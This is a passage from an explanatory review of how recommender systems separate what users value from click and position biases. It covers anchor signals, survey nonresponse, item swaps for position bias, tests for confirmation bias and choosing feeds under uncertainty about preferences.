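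The unknown $k$ matters less for this rule than for the ranking. In the example, $k = 0$ and $k = 0.5$ lead to different recommendations only if outside options are worth between about 5.3 and 5.6. This is because $k$ can reverse the order of two items only if their choice scores differ, and then the user is also more likely to accept one than the other. But if the user would accept almost anything, the rule reduces to ranking by enrichment, and $k$ matters as much as it does for the ranking.

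The researchers tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside options. The rule gave users more enrichment than ranking items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks, whether the platform knew the true values or had to estimate them. When the outside options were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks also did better than ranking by ratings, because it kept users away from those worse options. The results are evidence that the estimation works if the model is right, since the data came from the same model that the platform then fitted. The researchers also assumed that the platform knew the average enrichment of outside options, perhaps from a brief survey.

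A second test used ratings from MovieLens, a site where members rate films and get recommendations. The data include 32 million ratings but no clicks, so the researchers simulated clicks. They sampled 25 ratings per user, treated each as a choice, and generated the list of films that a recommender might have shown at the time. They set $\lambda_F$ to 1, arguing that temptation doesn't affect ratings on a site that people visit mainly to rate films. This makes $k$ zero and enrichment equal to the feedback score. They then treated the fitted model as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds, in which their rule again did better than ranking by ratings or clicks. The test can't show whether ratings measure enrichment, because the researchers assumed that they do. It also didn't involve real people choosing between the recommendations.

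### Anchoring value to one signal

Anwar and colleagues leave the relation between feedback and utility partly open. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, assume this relation for one signal and infer it for the others from data. Let $V$ be 1 if the user values a recommendation and 0 if not. The platform cannot observe $V$, but it can observe several behaviours, such as clicks and replies. It also observes an *anchor*, a strong signal for which it takes the probability that $V = 1$ as known. Milli and colleagues used Twitter's "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

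The calculation is easiest to follow if pressing the button depends on value alone. Write $\varepsilon$ for the probability that the user values an item despite pressing the button, and suppose that users value half of all items. By Bayes' rule, users press the button on valued items at $2\varepsilon$ times the overall rate, and on other items at $2(1-\varepsilon)$ times that rate. Now look only at items that users retweeted, say. Let $p$ be the share of these that they value, and $R$ the rate at which they press the button on them, relative to the overall rate. Then

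$$R = 2\varepsilon p + 2(1-\varepsilon)(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-\varepsilon-R/2}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this simplifies to $p = 1 - R/2$. If people press the button a fifth as often on items they retweeted as on items in general ($R = 0.2$), they value 90% of the items they retweet. If they press it 0.8 times as often on items they clicked ($R = 0.8$), they value 60% of the items they click.

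Twitter's data were more complicated, because people often click on a notification to see what it is about before pressing the button. The researchers therefore allowed pressing to depend on value and on whether the user had seen, clicked or opened the notification, and did the calculation separately for each combination of these behaviours. This requires that the button carry information about value in every combination, that a press mean the same thing in all of them, and that pressing not affect the other behaviours.

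The platform also needs to know how often users see, click and open the notifications they value. The researchers estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users opened 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones. If they also opened 2% of the chosen notifications they didn't value, they must have opened 8% of those they did, because the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. Milli and colleagues call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise the click rate without raising value. In that case, the extra clicks on gossip would count as evidence that people value it, which is the error the method is meant to correct.

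They fitted the model to three days of notifications sent to millions of users, and compared it with two simpler versions. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification after each behaviour:

| Behaviour | All behaviours depend on value alone | Some depend on each other, but clicks don't affect the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
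| Open | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Negative probabilities are impossible, so the simplest version of the model must be wrong. By the formula above, −1.19 means that people pressed "See less often" about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications overall. If pressing depended on value alone, the rate on clicked notifications could be at most twice the overall rate. In the full model, the difference arises because people look before they judge.

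All three columns use the same data and the same anchor, so the estimated value of a click depends heavily on the assumed links between behaviours. Milli and colleagues preferred the full model because its results matched their expectations, one of which was that a click should make it more likely that the user values the item. This is a sensible way to detect a bad model, but it means the full model's 65% figure is not independent evidence that people value what they click.

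### When the anchor is wrong

A small error in $\varepsilon$ does little harm in the simple case. Suppose users value 10% of the items on which they press the button, but the platform assumes they value none. Where $R$ is 0.3, it estimates a value of 85% instead of 94%, and where $R$ is 0.8, it estimates 60% instead of 62.5%. The estimates move towards 50%, but they keep their order unless users value more than half of the items on which they press the button.

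The harm is greater if the anchor means different things to different people. Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, report that hiding a post on Facebook is usually strong evidence that the user didn't want to see it. But a small group of people hid almost every post in their News Feed, including posts they had liked or commented on. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email* quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who reported that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, some of them to mark posts as read.

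Someone might hide half of all posts but 90% of the posts they like. For liked posts, $R$ is 1.8, and a platform that assumes $\varepsilon = 0$ concludes that this person values only 10% of them. Facebook's engineers solved the problem by giving hides less weight for these users. They noticed it because these users had liked the posts they hid, so in effect the engineers trusted likes more than hides. Milli and colleagues decided against using Twitter's favourites as an anchor, because people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. A platform can't tell which button to trust from the counts alone, and needs research on the people who press it.

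An anchor also can't reveal a problem that users never report with it. If the gossip reader regrets every click but never asks to see less gossip, the calculation will still count gossip as something this reader values. The platform has to ask such users directly to learn about their regret.

### Do people know what they will like?

There is good evidence that asking users adds information. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied a MovieLens prompt that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after making the forecast. The researchers compared these forecasts with predictions by the site's own recommender and by several models trained on up to 33 million ratings.

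| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Trained models | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

Adding the member's forecast to all the information the models had cut the mean squared error by 26%. The forecasts also better predicted the part of a rating that the member's average and the film's average leave unexplained, so the improvement isn't only due to some members rating everything highly. Members' advantage in ranking their own films was less clear, because the gap between them and the trained models was within statistical error.

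A member might also rate a film to match an earlier forecast. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen, so the forecast couldn't have influenced the rating. The correlation was still 0.67, although the models did at least as well on these older, heavily rated films.

The study shows that people can predict their own ratings, which isn't quite the same as predicting what is good for them. Someone who thinks they ought to admire slow films may predict four stars and then give four stars, despite being bored throughout. The same bias affects both the prediction and the rating, so their agreement can't reveal it.

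### Inconsistent ratings

People don't always give the same item the same rating twice. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which 67 people rated trailers in five consecutive trials. They gave a trailer the same rating all five times in only 35% of cases, two different ratings in 50%, and three or more in 15%. In retests of film ratings, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a person's two ratings of the same film has been between 0.56 and 0.82 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, each rating is typically off by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points.

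The formula for enrichment amplifies this noise because it multiplies the feedback score by $1 + k$. Suppose each rating has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, $k$ is known to be 0.5, and the choice scores are exact. B is then more enriching than A by 0.75, but the platform would put A first 24% of the time. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce the noise, but people rarely rate a film more than once, so the platform has to use information from other items and users.

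### Who answers?

Most people don't answer when asked for feedback. In the MovieLens study, 98.8% of 3 million prompts went unanswered. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou shows a one-question survey with about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The survey appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

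Survey nonresponse is a problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, found that some TikTok users are much more willing than others to answer surveys in their feed. To correct for this, they train a second model to predict the probability that a user will answer, and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts three times as much as one from someone with a 3% chance.

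Whether weighting works depends on why people answer. Suppose users like half of the videos they see, and answer 3% of surveys about videos they like but only 1% of surveys about the rest. Then 75% of the answers will be favourable. If this is because habitual respondents happen to like more videos, and the model can identify these people, weighting brings the figure back to 50%. But the same person may be three times as likely to answer after a video they liked. Weighting can't correct for that, because the prediction model is trained on who answered, without data on how people who didn't answer felt.

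The survey provides very little information without an assumption about the users who didn't answer. In this example, 2% of views get a response and 1.5% get a favourable one. The share of views that users liked could therefore be anything from 1.5%, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, to 99.5%, if they were all happy. The comparison of satisfaction after short and long sessions could also be distorted if people who regret staying so long are less likely to answer.

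Researchers on industrial systems often treat survey answers as close to the truth. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses them as an "approximate ground-truth" for measuring how far behaviour departs from satisfaction. To support their own survey, Li and colleagues report that people who say they are satisfied with a video engage with it more than they usually do, and that dissatisfied people engage less. This is useful evidence that people aren't answering at random. But general agreement between answers and behaviour doesn't show whether the answers are reliable when behaviour is misleading, which is when a platform most needs surveys.

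Li and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in two parts of the app. Training the ranking system on survey answers raised the measure of satisfied answers by 0.9% and 0.5%, respectively, and watch time by 0.6% and 0.5%. The answers suggest that users liked the videos more. However, the survey appears during the video, when a user may still be enjoying it. The late-night viewer in the earlier example would presumably answer "satisfied" then, but might answer differently the next morning after losing sleep.

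### Answers about the person one would like to be

Explicit feedback can also be *aspirational*, describing what people wish they liked. The Quickflix customers who rented highbrow films and left them on the shelf may have been choosing what they wished they enjoyed. If ratings contain aspiration, the enrichment formula increases the error. Suppose item B is a documentary that gives the user 3 units of enrichment, but they rate it 4.5 because they feel they should like it. They never feel like watching it, so its choice score is 0. The formula treats the whole gap between rating and choice as evidence of low temptation, so it gives its highest estimates to items that people praise and avoid. With $k = 0.5$, it puts the documentary's enrichment at 6.75.

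It is hard to tell from data how common this is. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists of interests between readers. But on average, only 23% of the categories that appeared in either a reader's stated interests or their most-clicked categories appeared in both. Aspiration or impulsive clicks could explain the mismatch, or a reader might have listed two main interests and also follow the occasional story about something else. The researchers favour an explanation of this last kind and don't regard the mismatch as a failure of the profiles.

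General questions about oneself probably invite more idealised answers than questions about a particular video. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed thousands of people recruited through a Chinese community for software developers, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept recommending things that looked interesting but turned out not to be. Zou and colleagues recognise that people may say this and stay, so they also studied behaviour. On a video platform, no longer counting views that seemed to fit this description as ordinary signs of interest raised next-day retention by up to 0.67%. This supports the idea that such recommendations drive people away, but it isn't evidence that 70% would leave, and people also return to apps out of habit.

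Whether aspiration is a bias depends on what the recommender is for. Brown argues that a good recommender should respect *second-order preferences*, preferences about what to want, such as a wish to be less interested in celebrity gossip. Brown thinks a recommender can't infer these from behaviour and could hardly avoid asking about them. By that standard, the wish to be someone who watches documentaries is part of what the platform is trying to learn, though it is a source of error if the aim is an enjoyable evening. A platform can better separate enjoyment from aspiration by asking "Did you enjoy this?" and "Would you like to watch more things like this?" as two questions, because a user bored by a documentary may sincerely answer no to the first and yes to the second.

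## When does changing what users see separate liking from bias?

A platform controls the feed, so it can change how an item appears and record the effect on clicks, without having to rely on what users tell it. This works best against position bias, because the platform can move an item to another slot without changing the item.

### Swapping two items

In the standard model of position bias, a user clicks an item only after examining its slot and finding the item attractive:

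$$P(\text{click on item } i \text{ in slot } k) = \theta_k\, r_i.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that the user examines slot $k$, and $r_i$ is the probability that the user clicks item $i$ after examining it. Search engineers call $r_i$ the item's *relevance*.

Suppose item A always appears first and 40% of users click it, while item B always appears second and 25% click it. Users may examine both slots every time and like A better, or they may examine the second slot half as often as the first, in which case 50% would click B if it came first. Collecting more sessions with the same ranking won't show which explanation is right. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) criticize existing methods for reporting a single estimate of each parameter without indicating its uncertainty. Their model gives each parameter a distribution of plausible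 values. They concede that shrinking every distribution to a single point would fit the clicks at least as well, so the spread is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

The platform swaps the two items for some randomly chosen users and finds that 20% of them click A in second place, compared with 40% in first. Since A is the same item in both slots, users must examine the second slot half as often as the first. B got clicks from 25% of users in second place, so it would get clicks from 50% in first. B is therefore the better item, and the original ranking put it second.

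The swap identifies relevance only up to scale. Users may always examine the first slot and click A 40% of the time, or they may examine it 80% of the time and click A on half of those occasions. The items rank in the same order either way.

But relevance in this model is still a rate of clicking. If the gossip reader clicks gossip on impulse wherever it appears, $r_i$ includes that impulse. A platform can measure the effect of a slot by moving the item, and the effect of a lurid thumbnail by showing the same video with a plainer one, but it can't measure the impulse this way because it can't show gossip without whatever makes gossip tempting.

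### Which swaps are enough?

Separating liking from bias doesn't require showing every item in every slot. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) represents slots as nodes in a graph and links any two that have shown the same item. It proves that clicks identify relevance up to scale if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that every slot can be reached from every other by following links.

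The reason is short. Suppose two sets of parameters, $(\theta, r)$ and $(\theta', r')$, predict the same clicks. If item $i$ has appeared in slots 1 and 2, then

$$\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_1'} = \frac{r_i'}{r_i} = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_2'}.$$

The two sets therefore differ by the same factor in both slots. In a connected graph this factor is the same everywhere, so only the scale remains unknown. But suppose items have moved between slots 1 and 2 and between slots 3 and 4, but never between the two pairs. Doubling the examination probabilities of slots 3 and 4 and halving the relevance of everything shown there would leave the predicted clicks unchanged. It could also put items from different pairs in the wrong order. Moving one item from slot 2 to slot 3 would rule this out. In general, a graph in $K$ separate pieces needs $K-1$ such moves.

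Some moves are much more efficient than others. The number of times the platform must show item $i$ in each of slots 1 and 2, for a given precision, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r_i\theta_1} + \frac{1}{r_i\theta_2} - 2.$$

For an item with a relevance of 0.5 and slots that users examine 100% and 50% of the time, this comes to 4. For an item with a relevance of 0.1 and slots that users examine 100% and 10% of the time, it is 108, so the platform needs 27 times as many displays.

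A platform can't detect a disconnected graph from how well its model predicts clicks. In a simulation where the graph was in two separate pieces, three standard methods predicted click probabilities almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with true relevance at only 0.58 to 0.83. After a single well-chosen move, the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1.

The graph is more likely to be disconnected when engineers account for more sources of bias. If examination also depends on how a result looks, each combination of slot and appearance becomes a separate node. In one large set of real search logs, Chen, Liu and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of slot and result type, which formed 2,900 disconnected parts of the graph. Where moving items is impractical, they suggest assuming that users examine similar nodes, such as neighbouring slots, equally often. This connects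 the graph without new data, but the estimates are wrong to the extent that users examine those nodes differently.

### Learning from similar items

Many companies use a *two-tower model*, in which one neural network scores the item and another scores the circumstances in which it appears. The common version adds the two scores on the log-odds scale instead of multiplying probabilities. In the example, A's odds of a click are 2:3 in first place and 1:4 in second, which differ by a factor of about 2.7. Applying the same factor to B gives it a 47% chance of a click in first place instead of 50%.

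The difference doesn't matter for A and B, because B also beats A when both are in second place. It can matter for items that never share a slot. Suppose item C has only ever appeared first, and 48% of users click it. The multiplicative model ranks B above C, but the additive model ranks C above B. Moving other items between slots can show which model is better. If 80% of users click an item in first place, the multiplicative model predicts that 40% will click it in second place, and the additive model predicts 60%.

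*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that two-tower models can separate liking from bias without swaps if similar items appear in different slots. Two football reports with almost identical features should be about equally attractive, so if one appears first and the other third, the difference in their clicks comes from the slots. This approach requires attractiveness to change smoothly with the features, and it gets harder as engineers add features because fewer items have a close match.

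Hager and colleagues also explain why two-tower models tend to get worse when the old system that collected their training clicks was better at ranking. They prove that the old system does no harm if the new model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the data identify its parameters. If the model is wrong, and its errors are related to where the old system placed items, the old system can make the errors worse. In one of their simulations, the old system ranked items by 136 features and the new model had only 100. This kind of error would arise if editors put breaking news at the top by hand and the model had no data on which stories were breaking. It could then attribute clicks to the top slot that were due to the stories.

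In the simulations, giving more weight to displays of an item in slots where it rarely appears removed the extra error, but not the error due to the model itself. The weighting had no effect when every item always stayed in the same slot.

### What shuffling costs users

The simplest way to get the necessary variation is to shuffle the whole list for some users. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for plumbers, wedding planners and other professionals, decided against this. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, explains that shuffling would have led to worse matches and might have damaged the company's reputation. It might also have changed the bias the company was trying to measure, because people who notice that a list is in no sensible order may stop trusting the top result and read more of the list. An experiment with random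 lists could therefore underestimate position bias in ordinary ones.

Thumbtack instead swapped one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring results in each search it included. Each swap does little harm and is hard to notice, but the platform has to multiply the ratios between neighbouring slots to compare distant ones. If each of the nine ratios between ten slots has an independent error of 5%, the comparison of the first slot with the tenth has an error of about 15%. *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) reports that a milder form of randomisation performs about as well as a more disruptive one and reduces engagement less.

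A platform may not need new swaps. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses variation that already exists because companies run several versions of their ranking system. If one version puts an item second, another puts it fifth, and the platform assigns users to versions at random, then whether a user sees the item second or fifth is also random. The versions must serve the same mix of users and searches. Ordinary A/B tests usually meet this condition because they assign users at random, but a comparison of December's ranking with January's may not. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the approach to cases where examination also depends on the context.

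None of these methods helps with items that never appear in the list. As De Pasquale and colleagues note, the absence of a click may then mean only that the user never saw the item. Showing users random items from the catalogue would provide data on these items, but Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025) write in *BPL* that such data are hard to obtain because random recommendations inevitably make users less satisfied.

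A platform that has random-exposure data still has to decide how to use them. Kang and colleagues used three datasets of ratings to compare an ordinary model with one designed to correct for bias. The corrected model was better at predicting ratings of randomly shown items but worse at predicting ratings of items that users had encountered normally. A platform that tests its models only on normal use would therefore reject the correction.

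### Trust in the ranking and competition between items

The multiplicative model assumes that a slot affects only whether users examine an item. But users may also click a poor item because they trust the system that put it first. In the model used by Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, a user who examines slot $k$ clicks a relevant item with probability $\epsilon_k^+$ and an irrelevant one with probability $\epsilon_k^-$. If item $i$ is relevant with probability $r_i$, the click probability is

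$$\theta_k\left(\epsilon_k^+ r_i + \epsilon_k^-(1-r_i)\right) = \alpha_k r_i + \beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the probability that an irrelevant item in slot $k$ gets a click, and $\alpha_k$ is how much higher that probability is for a relevant item. The extra term $\beta_k$ represents clicks that the slot would attract for any item.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4 in first place, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0 in second. An item with a relevance of 0.2 gets clicks from 52% of users in first place and 10% in second. A platform using the multiplicative model will conclude that moving an item from second place to first multiplies its clicks by 5.2. An item with a relevance of 0.4 gets clicks from 20% of users in second place, so the platform will predict that 104% of users will click it in first.

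Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no reweighting of clicks can correct for trust that varies by slot. They subtract $\beta_k$ as well as dividing by $\alpha_k$. Finding the relation between two slots in this model requires moving two items of different relevance. In the example, the first item's click rate is 10% in second place and 52% in first, and the second item's is 20% and 64%, so an item with a 15% click rate in second place should get 58% in first. Relevance is now identifiable only up to scale and an added constant, which preserves the order of the items.

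Items can also affect each other's clicks. Suppose users read from the top and stop at the first item they click. Whether they reach the second slot then depends on what is in the first. Suppose also that A's 20% in second place came from lists headed by an item that half of users click, and B's 25% from lists headed by one that a fifth of users click. Users then reached A 50% of the time and B 80% of the time, so B would get about 31% in first place, less than A's 40%. To avoid wrongly ranking B above A, the platform must either model this behaviour or make sure that A and B appear below the same mix of items.

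Among Thumbtack customers who contacted exactly two professionals from the same list, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first. Simple models that assume users work through a list from top to bottom can't explain this.

The usual corrections for bias fail if users compare everything on the screen before choosing. These corrections adjust each click or non-click for how the item appeared, then average the results. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) shows that they can be unbiased only if the click probability has the form $\alpha r + \beta$, where $r$ is the item's relevance and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't depend on $r$. When users choose according to Luce's rule, an item's share of clicks is its relevance divided by the total for the screen, which doesn't have this form. If the other items have a total relevance of 0.1, raising an item's relevance from 0 to 0.1 raises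 its share from 0% to 50%, but raising it again to 0.2 raises the share only to 67%.

The result doesn't rule out fitting a choice model, such as logit, to whole screens. But Oosterhuis adds that this alternative isn't generally guaranteed to find the true relevances either. It does so only if no other relevances would fit equally well with unlimited data.

### A bias that goes with the user

Position bias depends on the slot, which the platform can change. Some biases depend on how a user perceives experiences and affect the user's behaviour in every slot. The simulated user of Biechy and colleagues, who learns by trial which options are good, has such a bias. In the static version of the model, $u$ is the probability that a good experience seems good to the user, and $v$ is the probability that a bad one does. They play the same role as $\epsilon_k^+$ and $\epsilon_k^-$ do for trust in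 the ranking.

Suppose one option is good 90% of the time and another 50% of the time:

| User | First option seems good | Second option seems good |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90% | 50% |
| Biased, $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.1$ | 73% | 45% |
| Biased, $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.7$ | 25% | 45% |

The first biased user still prefers the better option, because $u$ is larger than $v$. The second comes to prefer the worse option, and an observer who trusts that user's choices will make the same mistake.

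Watching a user's choices for longer doesn't help separate liking from bias. In the model, the user starts with beliefs about how often each option is good. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from these beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. This rule is called *Thompson sampling*. Under it, the choices of a biased user facing true rates of 90% and 50% have the same distribution as those of an unbiased user facing true rates of 73% and 45%. Both users start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. Whichever option they choose, it seems good to both with the same probability, so their updated beliefs have the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to every later choice.

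So no method that uses only the choices can be right more than half the time about both users. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, machine learning classifiers got 50% right, as the theorem predicts.

The model assumes that whether an experience was good is separate from how it seemed to the user. That makes sense for a repair video, which either helps to stop the leak or doesn't, but less sense for a comedy. If a user finds a sketch funny, it is hard to see what it would mean for the experience to have actually been bad. For items whose whole value lies in how they seem, one could take the perceived rates as the user's utilities, and then there would be no bias to find.

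### How a user gets stuck

With confirmation bias, what a user perceives also depends on what they expect. Biechy and colleagues assume that such a user always recognises a good experience, but recognises a bad one with a probability of at most

$$C(1-m)^p,$$

where $m$ is the user's current expectation that the option will be good, $C$ is positive and $p$ is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the fewer failures they notice.

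With $C = 1$ and $p = 2$, a user whose expectation starts at two thirds notices at most 11% of failures at first. Each apparent success raises the expectation. After ten, it is 92%, and the user notices at most 0.6% of failures. Because $p$ is greater than 1, the chance of noticing a failure falls so quickly that the user may never notice another. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the user's beliefs about the other options, the user has a positive probability of choosing the same inferior option forever. They call this a *confirmation trap*.

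In one simulation, the four options were good 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Compared with always choosing the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased users got stuck on the option that was good half the time. However, users started out expecting that option to be good 67% of the time and each of the others 25%. Presumably, fewer would get stuck if they began with no favourite.

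The proof for static bias doesn't carry over to confirmation bias, because an option's apparent success rate rises with the user's confidence and no fixed rate can replace it. That leaves open whether choices alone can reveal this bias. For example, someone may have watched the same channel every night for a year because confirmation bias keeps them there or because the channel is good.

Comparing many users might help if an option is equally good for all of them. If most people abandon a repair video after trying its advice, those who keep returning to it stand out. Biechy and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could classify most users without any intervention. They warn that a biased population can look exactly like an unbiased one if the quality of the options can vary without restriction between users. Differences in taste are common on entertainment platforms, so the approach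 seems more promising for tutorials than for comedy.

### Forcing an option to fail

An observer can reveal confirmation bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user notices the failures and leaves, while a user with strong confirmation bias perceives them as successes and stays. Suppose a user has the beliefs of someone who started with no information and then saw four successes and no failures. That user expects the option to be good 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to be good 23% of the time, while a user who mistook every failure for a success expects it to be good 95% of the time.

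Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures will distinguish the two users with any required accuracy, provided the biased user is already unlikely to notice failures. For the beliefs in this example, their formula guarantees their target accuracy after 260 rounds. Simulations reached it in 16 rounds when the observer also forced the user to keep choosing the option. When users could choose freely and the option failed only when they picked it, this took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user suffered fewer failures because they could stop choosing it.

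The amount of bias matters a great deal:

| Failures the biased user notices at the start | Rounds with forced choices | Rounds with free choices | Failures for an unbiased user, forced and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 16 | 27 | 16 and 10 |
| 8% | 18 | 34 | 18 and 10 |
| 11% | 24 | Not within 600 | 24 and not reported |

The first row shows the main simulation, in which users notice about one failure in 3,600. The gentler test works for these users and for those who notice 8% of failures. It never reaches the required accuracy for users who notice 11%, presumably because too many of them notice a failure early and leave, as unbiased users do. Most people with a confirmation bias surely notice more than 11% of failures, so the gentler test may fail for most of the people it is meant for.

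The test can miss static bias completely. If $v$ is zero, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so forced failures look the same to a biased and an unbiased user. If $v$ is 0.1, a biased user sees about one in ten forced failures as a success. The two users are then no longer equivalent, but the difference may take a long time to show up in their choices. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify this kind of bias.

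Forced successes would reveal a bias that forced failures can't, because a user with $u = 0.8$ would perceive a fifth of the forced successes as failures, while an unbiased user would perceive none as failures. Forced successes would also be more pleasant for users. But a platform can guarantee a failure by serving a broken video, whereas to guarantee a success it would have to know what the user likes.

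### Tests with a language model

Biechy and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in both roles. As an observer of ordinary choices, it identified biased users no better than chance (49% to 51% accuracy). When its input included a record of the forced failures, its accuracy was 68% with forced choices and 55% with free ones. Its confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. With forced choices, it gave a randomly chosen biased user a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one up to 92% of the time.

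The model played the role of the user. It read how well an option had done in the past, then read that the option had just failed, and reported the outcome. It wrongly reported success more often when the past record was better, up to 35% of the time. When the option had actually succeeded, the model always reported success.

This pattern resembles confirmation bias, and the researchers consider it a close match to their definition, but the fitted values give that less support. The best-fitting values, $C = 36$ and $p = 1.17$, put the limit on noticing failures above 100% at every expectation the researchers tested, so the limit has no effect. Both the trap and the test depend on users noticing almost no failures once they are confident, but the model still reported most failures correctly. The experiment also can't show how people behave, and nobody has yet tried the method on them.

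### Is such a test worth it?

Swapping neighbouring search results barely affects each user, and a platform can combine the small effects from millions of searches because it is studying the positions of results rather than individual users. A test for confirmation bias has to determine whether one person is biased, so that person must experience enough failures to provide the evidence. Biechy and colleagues accept that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive on a real platform, where users would become frustrated or leave.

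The test would mostly burden people without the bias. Suppose 10% of users have it, and the test classifies 95% of each group correctly. Testing 1,000 people with the gentler version would identify 95 of the 100 biased users. It would also put the 900 unbiased users through about 8,600 failures in total and wrongly flag 45 of them, so nearly a third of the 140 users flagged would be unbiased.

Real users may also respond to failures in ways the model leaves out. A strongly biased user may leave because broken videos are annoying, and the test would classify this person as unbiased. A fan who has enjoyed a comedian for ten years has good reason to stay after three bad sketches, particularly if the platform made them bad on purpose. Biechy and colleagues therefore call for control groups to separate learning from annoyance, fatigue and distrust, and for independent evidence of whether the user's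 belief is correct.

They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can check the evidence against their belief. That would remove the deception, but people who know they are being tested may watch for failures more carefully than usual. The test would then underestimate their everyday bias, much as tests that use a visibly shuffled list can underestimate position bias.

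A platform could instead use failures that happen anyway, just as it can use the swaps that its own ranking experiments produce. If an update makes a recipe app's timer unreliable, the company can compare users who switch to another timer with those who don't, without harming anyone for the test. It would need to know that the timer failed for each of these users, and that those who stayed knew of an available alternative. Even then, it could learn little about any one person from a few such failures, though it might learn how common the bias is.

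## How should a recommender act when preferences remain uncertain?

A platform has to show something even when several accounts of a user fit the data, and it can rarely justify making someone's favourite videos fail just to find out more. It can bet on one explanation and build the best feed for it, or it can look for a feed that does acceptably under all of them. Take the reader who clicks gossip 80% of the time, and suppose the platform has narrowed the explanations to two. The table gives invented utilities per visit, and the last column shows the most each feed could fall short of the best feed for that user:

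| Feed | If the user prefers gossip | If the user prefers the report | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Report only | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Report on top, gossip one tap away | 8 | 7 | 2 |

A platform that trusts clicks picks the first feed, and one that is sure the user clicks on impulse picks the second. Whatever the user prefers, the third feed is close to the best but not the best. It still has the highest expected utility if the platform puts the chance that the user prefers gossip between 17% and 71%, so the platform can choose well without knowing what the user prefers.

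This kind of caution still needs assumptions. If the platform had to allow for every explanation that fits, including the self-defeating user, no feed would be safe. The cautious choice also depends on the scale of the utilities. If the numbers in the "prefers the report" column were ten times larger, which clicks in the gossip model could not rule out, the largest regrets would become 60, 7 and 10. The report-only feed would then be the cautious choice, because a mistake about a user who cares that much loses more utility.

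In the table, the third feed gives 7.5 on average if the two explanations are equally likely. A platform that knew which explanation was true could give 10 under one and 8 under the other, an average of 9. Asking the user could therefore raise the average by up to 1.5 units per visit, if the answer is reliable.

### Systems that trust one explanation

Some papers on new recommenders make the bet without discussing it. *IncVNM* (2026) describes a shopping system that learns a utility function from the order in which a user clicks the products on a page. It assumes that people click the product they like most first, then the next best, until nothing left interests them. Such a system would rank gossip above the report whenever the gossip reader clicked the gossip first.

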